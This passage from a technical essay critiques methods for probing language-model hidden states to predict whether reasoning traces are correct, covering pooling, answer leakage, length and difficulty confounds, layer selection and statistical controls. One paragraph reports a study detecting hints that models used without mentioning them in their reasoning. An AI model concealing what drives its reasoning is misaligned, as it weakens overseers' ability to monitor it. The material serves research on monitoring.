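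Chrabąszcz and colleagues also followed the probe's output token by token. Readings from the latest token alone changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The running average was smooth but responded less and less to new tokens. After 999 tokens, the next token moves the average only a thousandth of the way toward its own value, so a late error would hardly register. A running maximum of each coordinate was also stable, and the final score can still rise or fall because some of the weights are negative. An average loses much of what features of the whole curve, such as its trend and volatility, measure. Adding these features raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average where the ordinary probe was weakest.

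Taking the maximum works well when a few words determine how a text should be classified. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that the maximum nearly matched the best methods on one set of medical texts, where single words may have been enough to classify a text, but was less consistent elsewhere. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got the best results with the maximum on texts about social issues and corporate governance, but with the last token on texts about the environment. It also warns that the maximum is sensitive to outliers.

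Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. With a learned vector q, the weight of token i is

αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

and the score is w·(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b. The weights add up to 1, so the score is still a weighted average of token scores. But the weights depend on the hidden states, which means the probe as a whole is no longer linear. It can avoid diluting an error by giving most of the weight to the flawed step, provided that something in the hidden states marks that step.

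McKenzie and colleagues found that the advantage over a plain average was small, and that the plain average was best when there were few training examples. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between attention pooling and single tokens. At various points in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about general-knowledge questions, the probes predicted which of four options it would eventually choose, whether or not that choice was correct. Attention pooling was 88% accurate, a linear probe on one token 32%, and attention pooling trained on random labels 28%. The study did not test a plain average, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning the weights.

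Researchers have to keep the steps separate to locate an error, but averaging activations within each step can still help. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one set of attempts was 39% using step averages and 29% using the last token of each step. On another set, the two methods did equally well with the same model. The suggested explanation for the gains is that the last token mostly reflects what comes next.

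### Five windows on 89 traces

The window is the part of a trace that a probe uses. Yuan and colleagues compared several windows for the correctness of mathematical reasoning. They asked each model to number its steps and to finish with a line giving its answer, and fitted their main probe to the hidden state at the last token of the complete trace. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they report these results on 89 traces:

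| Window | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.787 | 0.634 to 0.840 |
| Last step | 0.754 | not given |
| Last token of the full trace | 0.800 | not given |
| Highest step score | 0.800 | 0.696 to 0.883 |
| Mean of step scores | 0.827 | not given |

The mean has the highest AUROC, as one would expect of a diffuse signal, but the table can't establish that averaging is better. The five AUROCs span only 0.073, while the interval for the first step is about 0.2 wide. The differences between the results could be more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all five come from the same traces, but Yuan and colleagues give no intervals for the differences.

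The 0.827 result also doesn't come from a probe on the trace average. The scores in the paper's two example traces are probabilities, 0.004 and 0.932. The paper probably averaged such probabilities, and their average can differ from the score of the averaged activations. The probe may also do worse at intermediate steps if it was trained only on the ends of complete traces, as the main design implies.

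The full-trace result is also puzzling. On 200 held-out problems, the same model and type of window gave an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.800 in the table. Yuan and colleagues don't explain this difference of 0.153, which is twice as large as any difference between the windows. It also affects their claim that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance, which is 0.787 divided by 0.800. If we count only performance above the 0.5 expected from guessing, the first step captures 96% of a full-trace result of 0.800, but 63% of one of 0.953.

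The first step often comes before any error. In one of the printed traces, the model correctly works out how much milk a herd gives in a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 to get a weekly total. A first-step probe would have to predict that error from something else, perhaps from how hard the problem is for the model.

The signal seems to appear at different points in different models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap in average score between wrong and correct traces was largest at step 1, at 0.41. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. Yuan and colleagues argue that neither pattern fits a probe that only measures the quality of finished text. An early gap would still fit a probe that detects problem difficulty, although they also found differences between traces of the same problem.

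*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* found little signal in the early steps of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. States from the first few steps gave an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 across layers. The state just before the answer marker gave 0.81, and adding the change over the last step raised this to 0.83. When the signal appears this late, averaging over the trace mixes a few informative steps with many uninformative ones. GSM8K problems are also probably more alike in difficulty than the competition problems that Yuan and colleagues used, so an early probe may have less variation in difficulty to use.

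### Windows that already contain the answer

The last token of Yuan and colleagues' full traces comes after the answer line, so their main probe may detect whether a finished answer looks right. Checking answers is a legitimate use of a probe, and Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to judge the intermediate answers in a trace. But a probe applied after the answer can't predict it, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model's hidden states reveal the outcome in advance.

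Cutting the trace just before the answer line often leaves the conclusion in the text. In Kirin's logic task, the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown, then writes the letter for its choice on a final line. The first version of the test used all the text before that line. Of the 1,557 readable answers Kirin checked, 871 (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning. The model also often wrote an empty answer line before it began to reason, so the cut removed the reasoning itself.

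A trace average over the same text has the same leak, but it is weaker. If the model states its conclusion in one of sixteen steps, that step makes up a sixteenth of the average. The conclusion may influence the average more than that, because any later steps that check or restate it also contribute.

To avoid the leak, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning and left out answers that had stated a conclusion by then. He chose this length without looking at the labels, by taking the longest window in which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe then reached an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 held-out answers, 45 of them incorrect. When it used everything before the answer line, its AUROC on the same set of questions was 0.782. The two figures come from different selections of answers, but they suggest that the signal doesn't depend entirely on the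 leak.

The rule that detects stated conclusions missed 15 answers that gave their conclusion in an unexpected format within the first 48 tokens. Excluding them slightly increased the probe's lead over a baseline that uses the model's confidence in each token, from 0.243 to 0.253. But even a window that doesn't contain the answer can carry information about when the answer will come. In a second set of questions, the probe's ability to rank answers to the same question depended largely on the wrong answer coming first.

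### Position in the trace

Hidden states also encode their position in the trace. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* trained linear probes to identify the step number from the state just before each "Step n" marker. Accuracy for step 1 was above 0.99 at every layer, which is unsurprising because that state comes before any reasoning. But steps 3 to 5 also became almost perfectly recognisable in the deeper layers of two of the three models. The probes still worked on solutions written without step markers, with accuracies above 0.84 at the best layers, so they don't depend on the marker alone.

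Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided long traces into tenths and trained linear probes to tell which tenth a token came from. Depending on the model and layer, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than any in the training data, the best probe fell from 36% to 21%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probes may use the token's position and the expected length of the trace rather than progress towards a solution.

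Averaging doesn't necessarily remove this information. Suppose one component of the hidden state grows in proportion to the token's position k, as k·g for a fixed vector g. Its average over N tokens is

(1/N) Σₖ k·g = ((N + 1)/2)·g

which is 100.5g for a trace of 200 tokens and 500.5g for one of 1,000. A linear probe on the average can then read the length of the trace, and if wrong traces tend to be longer, it can predict correctness without using anything about the reasoning. A component that tracks relative position, k/N, behaves differently. Its average is close to g/2 for any long trace, so it nearly cancels out.

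A last-step window has a similar problem, because the last step's number equals the number of steps in the trace. As a control for probes on AI agents' records, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cuts each record after a fixed number of turns and compares the probe with a baseline that has only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns. A probe that can't beat this baseline may be reading only position.

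Using the same number of tokens from every trace removes length as a direct cue, but later cut-offs change which traces remain. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of the last four tokens before each cut-off. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The number of traces fell from 1,500 at that cut-off to 566 at 512 tokens, and those remaining were mostly from hard problems. David attributes the probe's lower accuracy at later cut-offs to this selection rather than to a weaker signal in the hidden states.

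Selection doesn't explain the high score after four tokens, but difficulty may explain much of it. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the main model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At these rates, a classifier given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone, so it also detects differences within each group.

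Some of the labels may also be inaccurate. The models could write at most 512 tokens, so the 566 traces at the last cut-off had reached the limit. As in Kirin's first GSM8K test, some may be labeled wrong only because the model ran out of tokens.

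## How the choice of layer changes the result

Averages and windows determine which tokens a probe uses, but the probe also needs a layer, because every token has a hidden state at each one. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each token has 33 vectors, counting layer 0. Researchers usually choose among them by running a layer sweep. They fit a separate probe at each layer, using the same traces and labels, and compare the AUROCs.

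A rise in probe accuracy through the network is usually interpreted to mean that early layers stay close to the words, while later ones carry the results of computation. In the incorrect line "12 − 7 = 6", the layer 0 vector for "6" is the same as for any other 6. The state at that token can reflect that 6 is wrong only after some layers have brought in information from "12 − 7". By this logic, Yuan and colleagues take a signal in the upper layers as a sign of abstract representations rather than early processing of syntax.

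A layer sweep shows how easily a linear probe can read a property at each layer, not where the property first exists. Layer 0 already contains every word of the trace, spread over its tokens. Later layers combine these words with each other and with what the model learned in training. If the AUROC rises at later layers, something has become easier to read with a weighted sum of the activations, which could be the text's logic or its style.

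### What an average contains at layer 0

At layer 0, a token's vector is its embedding, which is a fixed list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If fᵥ is the share of tokens in a text that are token v, and eᵥ is that token's embedding, the token average and its score are

a = Σᵥ fᵥ eᵥ

s = w·a + b = Σᵥ fᵥ (w·eᵥ) + b

At the embedding layer, each token in the vocabulary has one fixed weight, w·eᵥ, so the score depends only on how often each token occurs, not on word order. "12 − 5 = 7" and "5 − 12 = 7" contain the same tokens and get the same score, although only the first is right. This holds for models like Llama, which encode position inside the attention computation rather than adding it to the embeddings. The trace average gives tokens in short steps more weight, but it still doesn't depend on the order of words within a step or the order of the steps.

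This makes layer 0 a useful test for probes on averaged activations. If the AUROC is as high there as at any other layer, word frequencies are enough to explain it. Word frequencies can capture much of a text's style, such as its use of hedges, formatting characters and the word "wait". They can even indicate length, because a token that occurs exactly once makes up 1/N of a text with N tokens. If the AUROC is much higher at a later layer, the probe is using information there that it couldn't get from word frequencies at layer 0.

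A low score at layer 0 doesn't rule out that surface features of the text predict the label, however. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but w has only 4,096 coordinates, so the probe can't give every token a separate weight. A text baseline that can, or that uses word order, may score higher.

The test also doesn't work for probes on a single token. The layer-0 vector of the last token identifies only that token, so almost anything that depends on the rest of the trace, including its style, must become easier to read at some later layer. An improvement over layer 0 is therefore nearly inevitable for a last-token probe like that of Yuan and colleagues, though it is informative for a probe on averaged activations.

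Single tokens can still reveal formatting at layer 0. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* trained probes to recognise the state just before the final-answer marker in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 0, accuracy was above 0.99 for the version trained on reasoning traces, 0.93 for the base model and 0.80 for the instruction-tuned one. The paper concludes that reasoning training makes the end of reasoning recognisable at earlier layers. But if layer 0 means the embeddings here, the probe can only have used the identity of the token before the marker, so it may have detected only a difference in punctuation or line breaks.

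### When the selected layer is the embedding layer

One study selected layer 0 for a probe on averaged states. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect incorrect steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's reasoning on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. One of their baselines was a logistic regression on the average hidden state of a step, and they chose its layer using a small validation set.

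Their own method builds a graph of how the model's internal features influence its output at the end of a step. A classifier then uses properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features. The table compares it with the probe and with the best of several baselines that use only the model's output scores for the next token:

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
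| Steps in the dataset | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Incorrect steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Layer selected for the probe | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| AUROC, probe on step averages | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| AUROC, best output-score baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUROC, graph classifier | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

Layer 0 came first on two tasks, but this is weak evidence that correctness on them is a matter of vocabulary, because the probe barely beats guessing and there is hardly any signal to locate. The Boolean test set, a fifth of the data, should contain only about 50 incorrect steps. With so few, the AUROC of a probe with no signal varies by about 0.04 from sample to sample, which is more than the 0.029 by which this one exceeds chance. The validation set was presumably no larger. If all layers are close to chance, which one scores highest is largely luck. A small nonlinear probe did no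 better, with AUROCs of 0.536, 0.544 and 0.560 at layers 0, 12 and 0.

The result is evidence against a strong linear signal in the activations averaged over a single step. The task is harder than judging a whole trace because Zhao and colleagues discard everything after the first incorrect step, so the probe has to detect the error where it happens. A probe on a whole trace can also use the error's consequences and the accumulated signs of style and difficulty.

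The probe may also have been weaker than it needed to be. On the arithmetic problems, the model got 94.8% of final answers right with three operators but only 52.8% with ten, so harder problems should contain more incorrect steps. If each operator takes one step and errors are equally likely at every step of a problem, a classifier given only the number of operators would reach an AUROC of about 0.60. This is a rough estimate, because Zhao and colleagues also filtered out steps whose labels were in doubt. Still, hidden states probably contain some information about the size of the expression, and the probe's 0.542 suggests that it made little use of that information.

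The graph classifier's results show that the model's computation contains more information than the probe captured. Logistic regression on the same graph properties reached 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738, so the advantage doesn't come from a more flexible classifier. But much of the signal is present before the step, since the original classifier still reached 0.687, 0.860 and 0.703 with graphs built at the last token before it. On GSM8K, including the step didn't help at all, so the classifier there may detect that a mistake is likely rather than that the model has made one.

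### Where the best layers lie

Yuan and colleagues report much higher AUROCs, and they locate the signal at 70 to 85% of the network's depth. Their own table of best layers only partly supports this. The layer counts below come from the models' published specifications, and the AUROCs are the cross-validated ones on 100 problems:

| Model | Best layer | Layers | Depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
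| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 | 28 | 96% | 0.918 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 36 | 75% | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 28 | 57% | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39 | 48 | 81% | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 | 64 | 50% | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 | 80 | 80% | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 32 | 50% | 0.703 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 32 | 25% | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 12 | 28 | 43% | 0.884 |

Only three of the nine models peak between 70 and 85% of the network's depth, and all three belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Five peak earlier. The best layers for Llama and Phi are at 50% and 25%, although Yuan and colleagues also write that the signal peaks in the upper third of the network in all model families. Late peaks do not correspond to strong signals either. The probe for Phi reaches an AUROC of 0.936 at 25% depth, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has the second-highest AUROC, peaks at 50%.

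The best layer is a crude summary of a sweep. If a curve is nearly flat from layer 16 to layer 27, small changes in the data can move its highest point anywhere in that range. The table covers only 100 problems per model, which is too few to establish that Phi represents correctness earlier than Qwen does or to support a general rule about 70 to 85%.

### How traces diverge by step and by layer

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* looks at both depth and progress through a solution. It measures how far the hidden state moves from one step to the next, using the tokens just before the step markers. These are the average distances at the last layer for the instruction-tuned Llama model on GSM8K:

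| Movement | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | −0.3 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | −4.3 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 | −13.4 |

Correct and incorrect traces start out alike, but towards the end the state moves less in incorrect traces. Its movement to the answer marker is 12% smaller. For the last two movements, the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups don't overlap. The same pattern appears among traces with exactly four steps, so it isn't just because incorrect traces have more steps. Problem difficulty could still play a part, because the comparison is between different problems.

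The probes show the same contrast between early and late steps, but the contrast between layers is weaker. The late-step probe that also uses the change over the last step averages an AUROC of 0.83 across layers and peaks at 0.87 at layer 29, but that peak comes from one random seed. Over three seeds, layer 21 has the highest average AUROC, 0.853, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A probe that uses only the state before the answer marker, compressed to 128 dimensions, does just as well, reaching 0.859 at layer 19.

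These differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, so the results don't show which layer is best. They also don't support the paper's conclusion that the path to the final state adds information about correctness beyond the state itself.

Length explains only a small part of the late signal. The number of steps alone gives an AUROC of 0.649, and the probe still reaches 0.847 after resampling to balance the lengths of correct and incorrect traces. Format may matter more, because the probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.60 on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without a prescribed format. It reached 0.73 on MATH-500, where the problems are harder but the model used the "Step n" format.

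The correctness probe may depend on features that correlate with correctness in one format but not in another. Another possible explanation is that unformatted solutions have no equivalent place to read the hidden state, but the probes for step number still worked on these solutions, so the chosen positions were at least comparable.

### Picking the winner

Comparing many layers also creates a statistical problem. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.70 at each of five layers, but measurements on two separate sets of problems vary by chance:

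| Layer | Selection set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

A researcher who picks the best layer on the test set will report a score of 0.76 and a peak at layer 28, both of which are products of noise. Picking on the selection set instead leads to layer 12, whose test score of 0.69 is close to the true value. The choice of layer 12 is just as arbitrary, but it doesn't inflate the test score. Reporting layer 12's selection-set score of 0.74 would be wrong because that score was used to choose the layer.

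Picking the layer with the highest AUROC inflates the result more when there are more layers and fewer traces. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces, the AUROC of a probe that does no better than chance has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 32 such probes would have an average AUROC of 0.62 if their errors were independent. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes make similar errors. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the best layer's AUROC would average about 0.55.

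A separate selection set uses up data, and with a hundred problems there is little to spare. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using every problem for both purposes, but never at the same time:

1. Split the problems into five parts and set one aside.
2. Within the other four parts, run an ordinary cross-validation for every layer and pick the layer with the best score.
3. Fit a probe at that layer to all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
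4. Repeat this with each of the other parts set aside and average the five scores.

The problems used to compute a score never influence which layer is chosen for it. All traces of a problem must stay together in both the inner and the outer splits, for the reasons given earlier. The procedure can pick a different layer for each outer split, so the final score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than one particular layer. If it picks layers 9, 27, 14, 30 and 22, the data don't support any claim about where the signal peaks.

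The scores in Yuan and colleagues' table of best layers come from ordinary cross-validation, without this safeguard. Only five of the nine models were also scored on separate problems, and the 72-billion-parameter model, which has the study's highest AUROC (0.977), is not among them. Those five scores are on average only 0.009 lower than the cross-validation scores, but the differences vary too much between models to tell how much the cross-validation scores are inflated.

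*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) uses nested selection. It trains probes to predict whether Qwen3 8B will decide to speak in a group conversation. Before the model began to reason, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation text. It was still below 0.70 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end.

Nested selection rules out a lucky choice of layer as the explanation for that final score, but the model's own text could still explain it. By the end, the model has written out its reasons, and Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point may recover information from them.

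### What a late peak can prove

Even a well-measured late peak doesn't have to come from complex computation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as an expert's supposed answer. They then trained nonlinear probes to recover the hinted option from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. For most types of hint, they used only traces that didn't openly mention the hint.

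The best layers were 20 of 36 for Qwen3 8B, 28 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 of 34 for Gemma 3 4B. Recovering the option requires no reasoning about the question, because the option is a letter in the prompt. But the state at a later token can contain that letter only after some layer has copied it there, and a probe may read it best at a much later layer.

Step number, a different property from correctness, also becomes easier to read in deeper layers. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, the accuracy of recognising step 5 was between 0.58 and 0.77 at layer 0, depending on the version of the model, and exceeded 0.90 only after layer 6. Format can also remain readable to the end of the network, as shown by a probe, discussed two sections later, that is perfect at layer 32 but reads format.

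For a probe on averaged activations, a late peak well above the layer-0 score on new problems is evidence that the probe uses more than word frequencies. It may be using valid reasoning, a typical order of phrases, the layout, the position in the solution or the difficulty of the problem. For a probe on a single token, a late peak could still come from word frequencies, because later layers can gather information about earlier words at that token.

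Repeating the layer sweep with probes for length, format and difficulty would make it more informative. If these probes peak at the same layers as the correctness probe, the sweep doesn't distinguish correctness from the other properties. If only the correctness probe's accuracy rises in late layers, the probe is less likely to be reading style, although researchers can test only some features of style. Measuring how well a probe detects validity at each layer, using texts with the same wording, is a more direct test. Experiments that steer the trajectory while the model writes can test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

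## Statistical controls: shuffled labels, known variables, and traces of the same problem

Choosing the layer on separate data removes one source of inflated scores, but the probe may still read something that accompanies correctness instead of correctness itself. Researchers use statistical controls to help distinguish the two. The weakest shuffles the labels, stronger ones remove the effect of variables such as length, and the strongest compares correct and incorrect traces of the same problem.

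### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label test, the researcher reassigns the labels at random, refits the probe with the same settings and scores it against the shuffled labels of new problems. Hidden states can't predict random labels, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher score usually means the procedure is flawed. For example, picking the best of 32 layers on the test set inflates the score with shuffled labels as well as with real ones.

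When each problem has several traces, giving each trace its own random label can't detect leakage between training and test traces of the same problem, because their labels are no longer related. To detect it, the shuffle has to move all of one problem's labels to the same other problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does something similar with models trained on formal tasks such as parity and bracket matching, by shuffling the labels of whole sequences. For parity, the mean accuracy of the control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

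Other results are less clean. In one of Kirin's experiments, probes pick the best of several candidate answers, where random choice would succeed 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin does not establish why. The weakest probe trained on real labels reached 40%, which is 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

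Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out any confound, even when the result is perfect. Suppose all correct traces are shorter than all incorrect ones and the probe uses only length. Its AUROC is 1 with real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and length. A wide gap between the two AUROCs shows only that something in the hidden states predicts the label on new problems.

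### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter test of how much a probe can memorise. Its probes predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task gives each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag throughout the data. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences by memorising each word's tag, which would not help if the labels were fully shuffled.

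Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations organise words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second than on the first (31.4 versus 26.0).

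*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a control task shouldn't be credited to the probe alone. The activations can help even when tags are random, because they can identify the word, and the word determines its tag. The paper's own probing method was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

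Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to reasoning traces in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took the hidden state of each token in a trace and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted which states would lead to a correct answer. States from early in a trace do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the trace.

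To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels. The AUROCs are averages over 25 tasks:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels, shuffled among states at the same position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The scores for random labels show that the probes can recover position to some extent. Shuffling labels among states at the same position preserves each position's success rate, so the scores in the last row estimate how much position alone contributes, which is a small part of the total.

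The rest could still come from question difficulty. States at the same position belong to different questions, so this shuffle also breaks the link between label and question. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve that link and show how much a probe can achieve by recognising easy questions.

### Regressing out a known variable

When researchers can measure a possible confound, such as length, they can remove it from the hidden states before they fit the probe. For each coordinate hⱼ of the hidden state and a variable z, they fit a straight line by least squares:

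hⱼ = aⱼ + cⱼz + rⱼ, where cⱼ = cov(hⱼ, z) / var(z)

The probe then uses only the residuals rⱼ. In the training data, no residual correlates with z, and neither does any weighted sum of residuals:

cov(w·r, z) = Σⱼ wⱼ cov(rⱼ, z) = 0

A linear probe's score on the residuals therefore can't correlate with z in those data. The researcher has to estimate aⱼ and cⱼ on the training problems alone and then apply them to the test problems.

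Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used this method on 444 programming tasks. The model, Qwen3 4B, passed the tests for about 40% of the tasks at its first attempt. The probe predicted this from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
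| Hidden state with prompt length regressed out | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Prompt length predicts success, but removing it lowers the probe's score by only 0.039. Three nonlinear models of prompt length scored no higher than 0.657, so a more flexible use of length wouldn't match the probe. These figures are averages over 50 random splits, and Di Cicco's margins of about 0.01 describe how the average varies with the split. With only 444 tasks, the uncertainty about how the probe would do on new tasks is larger, roughly 0.035 either way for the score of 0.881.

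The study's probe can't measure the quality of a particular solution. Every attempt at a task starts from the same prompt, and therefore the same hidden state, so the probe would give all the attempts the same score. It can only predict which tasks the model is likely to solve. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco controlled for prompt length but not for difficulty.

Regression also removes only the linear effects of a variable. Suppose three traces have lengths of −1, 0 and 1 after subtracting the mean, and one activation coordinate equals the square of these values, which gives 1, 0 and 1. The coordinate's covariance with length is zero, so the regression leaves its differences between the traces unchanged. A linear probe can still distinguish the medium trace from the short and long ones. Including the squared length in the regression would fix this example, but researchers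 rarely know what form the relationship takes.

A poorly measured variable also survives in part. Suppose a coordinate equals the true difficulty d, but the researcher only has a rating z = d + e. If the error e is independent of d and varies as much as d does, then c = 1/2 and the residual is

r = d − ½(d + e) = ½(d − e)

This residual still correlates at 0.71 with the true difficulty. Human difficulty ratings may have similar errors, because problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for a model.

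### When length is an effect of bad reasoning

Regression can also remove too much. In the same formula, let d now be the number of mistakes in a trace, z its length, and e everything else that affects length. Each mistake makes the trace longer because the model writes extra text dealing with the consequences. A coordinate equal to d measures mistakes perfectly, but after length is regressed out, its correlation with d is only 0.71. If length depended only on mistakes, the residual would be zero and the probe would perform at chance.

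The calculation is the same whether d is difficulty or mistakes, but the causal order differs. If hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, length is a confound and the researcher should remove it. But if bad reasoning produces long traces, removing length also removes part of what the probe is supposed to detect.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues found evidence that bad reasoning partly explains why some traces are longer. They collected 16 traces for each of 300 mathematics and 198 science questions from ten reasoning models. They then subtracted the average length and correctness of all traces for a question from the values for each trace. In most models, longer traces were less often correct even after this adjustment, so question difficulty can't explain the relationship.

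Feng and colleagues attribute it to failed branches, lines of reasoning the model starts and later abandons. The share of steps in such branches predicted correctness for all ten models in both subjects, more consistently than length did. When they removed failed branches from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially. Failed branches therefore seem to harm the reasoning that follows, as well as lengthen the trace.

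Failed branches can lengthen a trace, so regressing out length would unfairly penalise a probe that detects them. But padding can also lengthen a trace, so leaving length in isn't always right either. Reporting the score before and after the regression helps. A small drop, as in Di Cicco's study, means the probe doesn't depend much on a linear effect of the variable. A large drop is ambiguous unless the researcher knows why the traces differ in length.

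### A probe that reads only difficulty

A small example shows how difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model writes ten traces for each of four problems, and a probe gives every trace the success rate of its problem:

| Problem | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Score of every trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

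The 20 correct and 20 incorrect traces make 400 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. The correct trace scores higher in 310 pairs and the two scores tie in 60, so the AUROC is (310 + 30)/400 = 0.85. The probe is also perfectly calibrated. For example, 90% of the traces with a score of 0.9 are correct. But within any single problem, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The 60 ties are exactly the pairs of traces from the same problem. They make up 15% of the pairs here, but with 250 problems of each kind, only 0.06% of the pairs would come from the same problem. In a larger dataset, an ordinary AUROC therefore barely depends on whether the probe can tell a good attempt at a problem from a bad attempt at the same problem.

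One remedy is to give a baseline the same information about difficulty, or to test the probe only on problems of similar difficulty. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did both with short factual questions. Qwen3 1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of questions about well-known facts, 33.3% about obscure facts and 19.5% about events after its training data ended. Across all questions, a probe on the prompt's last hidden state was only 2.4 points more accurate than the strongest baseline, which could use these categories. On the obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best baseline.

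Both differences are within the variation between test folds. Kazei's result isn't universal, since a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat baselines built from the questions by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. But all of these probes use activations from the prompt, before the model answers, so they can't be used to compare two attempts at the same question.

### What a same-problem comparison removes

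Comparing traces of the same problem controls for difficulty without having to measure it. Suppose the trace average of attempt i at problem p consists of a part that all attempts share and a part specific to the attempt:

mₚᵢ = cₚ + vₚᵢ

Subtracting the activations of two attempts at the same problem cancels the shared part, cₚ, and leaves vₚᵢ − vₚⱼ. This removes the problem's topic, wording and difficulty, including aspects that no rating would capture. The cancellation is exact only if the shared part adds to the rest, but difficulty is the same for both traces in any case. The difference still contains everything that can vary between attempts, including both logic and style.

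The comparison works only for problems with at least one correct and one incorrect trace. If the model solves a problem with probability q, four traces include both kinds with probability

1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴

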